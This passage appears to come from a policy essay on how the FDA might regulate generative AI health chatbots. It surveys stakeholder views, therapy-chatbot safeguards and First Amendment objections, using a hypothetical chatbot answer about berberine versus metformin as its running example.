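Industry and some doctors disagreed about the need for new rules well before the paper appeared. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that the industry group AdvaMed thinks FDA already has sufficient tools, and that the American College of Radiology replied that the agency needs to update them. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, has since called for oversight based on risk.

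Provider groups are more concerned about who would be responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that they want FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them. Provider groups have an obvious interest in this outcome. But their argument is hard to fault in the berberine example, because no doctor takes part in the conversation and the user cannot inspect the model, which leaves only the developer to take responsibility for checking the answer.

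Advocates for patients tend to ask for protections that a general risk score may overlook. In a 2026 article, *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices*, Ruttenberg, a neuroscientist and autism advocate, objects that FDA's paper never mentions neurodivergent users. FDA proposes testing products across different groups, and Innolitics lists demographics, dialects, accents and literacy among the differences it would examine. FDA could add neurodivergence to that list without changing the rest of the framework. A person who takes words very literally might read "berberine may help" as a clearer instruction than the developer intended.

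According to Law360, FDA's outside advisers discussed therapy chatbots in November 2025 and proposed a button that would connect the user to a real person with one tap, limits on time spent in the app, and labels saying that the AI is not human. A similar button in a wellness app could connect the berberine user to a pharmacist. It would cost much more than a disclaimer, and the maker of a free app might not be able to afford it, but it would give the user a qualified second opinion before they stopped the drug.

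Free speech is a more basic objection to judging a chatbot by its answers. The First Amendment would protect a book arguing that berberine is better than metformin. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection, though it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that incidentally involves speech. A developer could argue that a rule against certain health answers restricts speech based on its content. The present boundary is easier to defend because it depends mostly on what sellers say to sell products, and courts allow more regulation of advertising.

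One reply to the free speech objection is that a chatbot is a product, and testing whether it works is different from censoring an author. Another is that the output may not be anyone's protected speech. In May 2025, early in a lawsuit against Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that the company's chatbots' output was speech under the First Amendment. Other courts may disagree, and users also have an interest in receiving information.

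The free-speech argument matters in practice even if it fails in court, because somebody would have to decide what counts as a wrong answer about berberine, and official sources can be wrong, as the CDC's rewritten page on autism and vaccines shows. A rule that made every chatbot repeat the government's current advice would be dangerous as well as legally doubtful. Requiring companies to test their products, publish the error rates and disclose who judged the answers would be easier to defend, since developers could still disagree with the government and users could see how often the chatbot gets things wrong.
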